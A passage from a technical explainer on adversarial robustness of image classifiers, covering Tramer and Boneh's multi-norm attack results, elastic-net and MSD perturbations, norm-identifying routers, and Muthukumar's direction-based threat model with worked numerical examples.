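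The artificial dataset is an extreme case, in which an attacker can use half the L1 budget to move x₀ to zero and half the L∞ budget to shift the mean of every weak feature to zero. The altered input then contains no information about the label, so whichever specialised classifier the router chooses can do no better than chance. Tramer and Boneh also show that, with other settings of the same data, a non-linear classifier can resist both pure attacks but no classifier can resist the mixture.

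The rotation experiments include a simple router that needs no trained norm classifier. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, so the defender can use the rotation-trained classifier whenever they appear. Tramer and Boneh point out that this rule achieves the best possible average accuracy for their two specialised classifiers, which by their figures is about 77%, compared with 73.0% for the best single classifier. They add that the rule may not be best when the attacker picks the most damaging perturbation type for each image. An attacker who knew the rule could fill in the black pixels, or split the budget between an L∞ perturbation and a small rotation.

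### Attacks that penalise two norms or switch between them

The elastic-net attack penalises both norms in a single perturbation instead of adding two. To first order, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁ − c g · δ,

where β sets the strength of the L1 penalty and c sets the importance of raising the loss. Each coordinate can be solved separately, which gives

|δᵢ| = max(c|gᵢ| − β, 0) / 2.

With β = 0, the perturbation is a scaled copy of the gradient, as in an L2 attack. As β grows, more of the small changes become zero, until only the coordinate with the largest gradient changes, as in the steepest L1 attack. For the eight-coordinate gradient with c = 1 and β = 1, the perturbation is (1.5, −1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Its effective sparsity is 2.57, between 1 for the L1 attack and 4.18 for the L2 attack.

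Researchers do not always treat elastic-net attacks as mixtures. Tramer and Boneh use the attack to test L1 robustness and discard any perturbation outside the L1 ball. A router that groups L1 with L2 can assign every elastic-net attack to that group without choosing between the norms. A router that separates L1 from L2 needs a cutoff value of β, and its choice for attacks near that cutoff will be close to arbitrary. This matters little if both specialised classifiers resist such attacks, which a defender can check by testing each classifier over a range of β.

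An attacker who used MSD against a deployed classifier could leave signs of two norms in one perturbation. The final perturbation always lies in the ball of the norm chosen at the last step, but earlier steps may have used other norms. Suppose several L∞ steps come first, and the last step uses L2 and ends with a projection onto the L2 ball. That projection shrinks every coordinate by the same factor, so the perturbation uses the full L2 budget while most of its changes remain nearly equal in size, as in an L∞ attack. Naming either norm alone would mislead the investigator, so a norm classifier needs to be able to report a mixture.

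### When direction matters as well as size

A defender who correctly identifies the norm and budget may still learn little about how dangerous a perturbation is. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, CVPR 2025) defines threat by a perturbation's direction as well as its size. A threat function d(x, δ) assigns a number to each perturbation δ of an image x, and the threat model permits every perturbation for which that number is at most ε. The usual norm-bounded threat model is the special case d(x, δ) = ‖δ‖ₚ. The norm depends only on δ, so it is easy to compute and works for any task, but it also gives a perturbation the same value whatever the image shows.

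The alternative measures how far δ moves the image in unsafe directions, which lead toward other classes. As the supplement by Muthukumar sets out, the calculation projects δ onto each unsafe direction u and divides by a distance g*(x, u) that depends on the image and the direction. The threat is then at least

max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g*(x, u)

for every unsafe u. The distances are chosen so that any image of another class has a threat above 1. A classifier that changes its answer for a perturbation with a threat of at most 1 has therefore made a real mistake, because the correct label has not changed.

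Suppose g*(x, u) is 4 for an unsafe direction u, and δ has an L2 length of 2. If δ points along u, its threat in that direction is 0.5. If δ is at 60 degrees to u, the threat is 0.25, and if δ points opposite to u, the threat is zero. All three perturbations have the same L2 norm, so a defender who knew only the norm and the budget would treat them alike.

In practice, the defender can't list every unsafe direction, so Muthukumar selects k representative images from each class. They are chosen to make the cosine similarity between the worst-represented image in the class and its closest representative as high as possible. If k were too small, the selection would miss dangerous directions.

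An attacker who followed this threat model would have no norm for an investigator to find. With a finite list of directions, the model sets one limit per direction, and the only other constraint is the pixel range. On CIFAR-10, 50 representatives for each of the nine other classes would give 450 limits. The best single step could then push at least 2,622 of the 3,072 coordinates to the ends of their range. A classifier that can only output L1, L2 or L∞ might well label this an L∞ attack with a very large budget, although the attacker never limited the largest change.
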